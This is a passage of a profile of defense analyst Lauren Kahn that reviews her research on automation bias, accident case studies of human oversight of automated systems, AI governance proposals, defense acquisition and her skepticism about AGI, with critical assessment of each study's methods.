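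The article's contribution is harder to judge. Horowitz called it "one of the sources" in one interview and "one of the inspirations" in the other, and the declaration clearly had more. Steene and Jenks trace its measure on unintended bias to the Pentagon's existing ethical principles for AI, and note that NATO has a very similar one. As an example of senior oversight, they give the reviews that the Pentagon's directive already required for autonomous weapons. Horowitz had also made the case for confidence-building measures with Paul Scharre, in a CNAS report dated the same day as the *Bulletin* article. He could have taken the idea into government without Kahn, though her work with him may have improved it.

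Sources also disagree about his share in the declaration. Krueger credits him with writing it, while The Daily Pennsylvanian says only that he "contributed to the launch". Steene and Jenks credit a number of people in the Defense and State Departments and in allied governments. Steene was there, so Krueger's version is probably too simple. Having written an article with one of the people behind the declaration does not make Kahn a co-author of the declaration itself.

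The Pentagon was interested in this research well before 2023. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Minerva Research Initiative, the Defense Department's programme for university social science, helped pay for the Horowitz and Kahn article in the *Bulletin*. Horowitz then moved from Penn to the Defense Department. His appointment probably did more to get the idea into policy than publication did, since he could argue for it inside the government.

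Kahn may still have worked on implementing the declaration. Her office was the Defense Department's lead for it in 2024, when the working groups were forming, and LLRX lists international norms for AI among her duties. No public document shows that she took part in the working groups' talks.

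## What has she worked on and argued at CSET?

At CSET, Kahn has worked mostly on automation bias, which she and Horowitz had warned officials about in 2020. She has also argued that the United States should govern AI through the agencies it already has, and that the Pentagon should adopt new technology faster.

CSET studies emerging technologies and their implications for national security. Its staff includes data scientists and specialists in biotechnology, cybersecurity and Chinese technology, according to CSET's *Our Team*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has funded it, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Kahn probably joined between July 2023 and late January 2024. The preprint of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), dated 30 June, lists her at CFR, and by late January CSET was promoting her work and describing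 her as its analyst. The staff list still gave her title as senior research analyst in July 2026.

### The automation bias experiment

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the evidence favours it. Horowitz and Kahn wanted to know who was prone to each. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would fall in between. They based this prediction on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with a little knowledge of a subject tend to overrate their understanding.

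They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples represented all adults except in China and Russia, where they covered only city residents. Each person had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features hidden.

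In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. In the control rounds, they got no advice. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining familiarity, experience and knowledge. They gave knowledge half the weight of the other two because only 25 people answered both quiz questions fully correctly. With other characteristics held at their averages, a person with the lowest score had a 20 per cent chance of switching answers after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent as the score increased, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. For familiarity alone, the chance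 rose more steeply, from 19 per cent to 29, then fell to 22.

The rise and fall fits the prediction, but the evidence for the fall comes from few people. The statistical model included the background score, x, and its square, with coefficients of 1.289 and −1.547. Its curve therefore peaks at x = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, but three-quarters of respondents scored below roughly 0.31. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.22.

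Switching also does not always mean relying too much on AI, since someone who drops a wrong answer for a right one has used the advice well. A separate check on accuracy partly addresses this objection. Among people who had done badly in practice, corrections made up about half of the switches that changed the result for those with little AI background, and nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot.

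Self-confidence also affected how often people switched their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. People were also more willing to follow a half-tested algorithm than a half-trained analyst, but they preferred the human when both had finished training.

Horowitz and Kahn defended using the public in their study by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do this task differently from the public. But real operators have much more training and must answer for their mistakes. *International Studies Quarterly* published the article in 2024.

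### Accidents with a human in the loop

Many policies on AI rely on a "human in the loop", a person who must approve or supervise what a system does. Automation bias weakens that safeguard, because the person may approve whatever the machine recommends. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and her CSET colleagues Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita used past accidents to show how this happens. The brief came out in November 2024, while Kahn was on assignment at the Pentagon, but she had finished her part of the work before she went there.

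They trace the problem to users, technical design and organisations, with a case study for each. The case about users is Tesla's Autopilot. In 2016 a driver died when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and ignored several alerts. US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023, but its remedy was a software update with more alerts and controls, and drivers needed no training to use it.

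Pilots have far more training than drivers, so aviation is a better test of what design can do. Airbus software sets hard limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing generally lets pilots override them. Both companies have good safety records, but both approaches have failed. In 2009, ice on an Air France Airbus caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew, facing a confusing burst of alerts, stalled the aircraft. Boeing added software to the 737 Max without explaining it adequately to pilots, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The crashes show that people cannot supervise a system that nobody has explained to them, but they are an odd example of automation bias, because pilots can hardly put too much trust in software they know little about.

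The military case is the most useful because it compares two systems with roughly the same technology. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS are air-defence systems that can identify, track and fire at targets without human action. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and training relied on rote drills. During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot had three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people in allied aircraft. In some of these, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the wrong target.

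The Navy gave sailors a larger role in identifying aircraft and taught them that the equipment could fail. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. The Patriot operators made the opposite mistake when they trusted a system that was wrong.

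Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, who may need to requalify when a system changes. They also recommend that designers keep to a consistent approach and tell existing users about any departure from it, and that organisations review their rules as the technology develops. These are sensible responses to the accidents, but a study of accidents can show how human oversight fails without showing how often it does. It cannot show whether the Army's approach or the Navy's is safer, or how many errors the recommendations would prevent.

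Kahn went further in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), an article for Perry World House. She wrote that the idea of a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security", and that requiring human control can cause accidents. The Navy, for example, tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn favours the US policy of requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", which keeps people responsible without making them control every step.

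However, a catapult launch is a poor guide to choosing whom to attack, because the launch is much the same every time and everyone agrees on what success looks like. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that scholars including Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo warn that AI advice can turn military operators into passive recipients. Some critics fear that this could undermine compliance with the laws of war. Kahn shares the worry about passive operators and wants better training and design. The disagreement is over whether the law should also require a human decision before an attack. Evidence that people often check machines badly does not show that an attack would be safer without the check.

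### West Point cadets

If training is the remedy, soldiers should do better than civilians. Kahn, the first author of the 2026 paper, tested this with Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, who works at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 West Point cadets to do the aircraft task, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

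The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9 per cent. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but testing made little difference to the young civilians.

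The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues concluded that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce algorithm aversion. These percentages are doubtful because they appear to include trials in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right, and a cadet who kept that answer was not rejecting advice. Each cadet did five easy rounds and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so 236 cadets would produce about 519 trials with advice in all, close to the paper's count of 516.

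The finding on automation bias holds despite this problem and may even be understated. Cadets were more accurate in practice, at 77 per cent against 52, so wrong advice probably contradicted them more often and gave them more chances to be misled.

It is less clear that training caused the difference. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became much more familiar in between. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. AI background had no significant effect in the adjusted comparison, which fits poorly with the earlier experiment. However, the smaller sample and the lack of a squared term in the model could have hidden a curved relationship. Kahn and her colleagues accept that they have not proved the cause.

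### Who should make the rules?

Kahn also co-wrote *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (2024) with Jack Corrigan, Owen Daniels and Danny Hague. They argued that existing federal agencies should govern AI in their own sectors, at least in the near term, because these agencies know their industries and can act sooner than a new one. Their test case was the Federal Aviation Administration, which can already certify aircraft and license pilots. They found that it probably needed no new powers over AI on board aircraft, but did need new procedures. Its software checks, for instance, depend on repeatable results, which AI systems may not give. It also lacked AI experts and good ways of testing AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed an independent body to license powerful general-purpose models. The senators' approach makes more sense for a model that people use in every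 sector, since no sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself. Corrigan and colleagues accepted that some chatbots may not fall neatly under any existing agency's authority.

Horowitz and Kahn took a similar view of international rules in their June 2025 article against using nuclear non-proliferation as a model. They argued that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical governance by sector, according to the summary on AI Frontiers' *Lauren A. Kahn* page. This is persuasive for most uses of AI, because hospital software and a targeting system need different rules. But arms control need not cover all of AI. Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear weapons when both saw danger in an unrestrained race, and Washington and Beijing could do the same for a few of the most powerful AI systems.

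Some contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, which Horowitz co-edited, took positions in between. They considered traditional arms control unsuitable but still wanted new international arrangements. One proposal was an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian applications.

By February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn were worried that governments were losing interest in even modest cooperation. Their CFR article *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* discussed the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in A Coruña, Spain. About sixty countries had endorsed the closing document at each of the first two summits, but only 35 did so in Spain, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Horowitz and Kahn partly blamed the Trump administration's upheaval of American alliances. Meanwhile,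 armed forces were adopting AI with patchy rules and little chance to learn from one another.

Horowitz and Kahn wanted middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain to continue the summits regardless of how much Washington and Beijing took part. The summits could take over some of the Political Declaration's work of helping states develop their own expertise and rules.

That could make the members' own forces safer, but it would do little to prevent a clash between American and Chinese forces, the kind of accident Kahn's earlier proposals for confidence-building measures were meant to avert. The two countries' leaders later discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS (2026).

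### Faster buying

In her articles on defense spending, Kahn continues to criticize the Pentagon's slowness, as she did at CFR. According to CSET, she and Horowitz argued in The National Interest in June 2025 that an outdated budget process keeps the armed forces from adopting new technology fast enough to deter growing threats. That November, she, Horowitz and Erin Dumbacher examined proposed reforms to military purchasing in *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, an article for CFR.

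Cheap drones help explain the urgency, because they change in months and a budget takes years to prepare. Kahn, Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that Ukrainian and Israeli drone operations marked a turning point. In a later article on one-way attack drones, which LLRX carried, Horowitz and Kahn said that commercial manufacturing and advances in AI had given even militant groups accurate weapons. Groups aligned with Iran were already using such drones against American forces.

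Slow procedures have a purpose, though. Detailed budgets let Congress see what it is paying for, and testing finds faults before soldiers depend on a weapon. Kahn's case studies of Tesla and Boeing show that new software can be dangerous when the people using it do not understand it. The risk that a cheap drone will fail is easier to accept than the risk that an operator will misread an air-defence system.

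The Pentagon's haste to use AI also led to a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over ethical limits on military use. Kahn commented on the dispute to CNBC in February 2026, according to CSET's *Anthropic faces lose-lose scenario in Pentagon conflict as deadline for policy change* (2026). The notice does not include her comments, so it does not show whether she took a side.

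### Artificial general intelligence

In her November 2025 article for Perry World House, Kahn doubted that AI's importance lay in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human cognition. She compared AI to electricity, the railway and the telegraph, technologies whose value came from their many ordinary uses.

*The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a September 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, makes this case at greater length. Horowitz and Kahn probably wrote it, but Vandenbroeck's repost does not name them, and Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) credits only "two analysts". The essay also compares AI to electricity and recommends teaching officials about automation bias, as Kahn has done elsewhere.

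Alongside its advice, the essay forecast that superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent, because the best language models still suffered from shallow reasoning, brittle generalisation and a lack of long-term memory. That forecast has aged badly. By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it did a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. Researchers can still disagree about what counts as AGI, as the essay pointed out, but governments can no longer safely assume that it is far off. In August 2026 CNAS advised policymakers to prepare for a world that is "moving toward AGI".

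The essay recommended putting practical AI to use quickly, as China was trying to do across its industries by 2027. It called for AI training throughout the US government, better data and computing systems, and more support for university researchers. It cited industry surveys in which 88 per cent of AI pilot projects never reached production. The advice holds even if AGI is near, because an agency with poor data and untrained staff will struggle to use a stronger model too.

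The comparison with electricity is harder to defend because AI, unlike electricity, can help design better versions of itself. Thousands of people improved electrical technology over many decades, and no country or company captured all the gains. But if AI speeds up AI research enough, the leading country could pull further ahead while its rivals are still adopting the previous generation of models.
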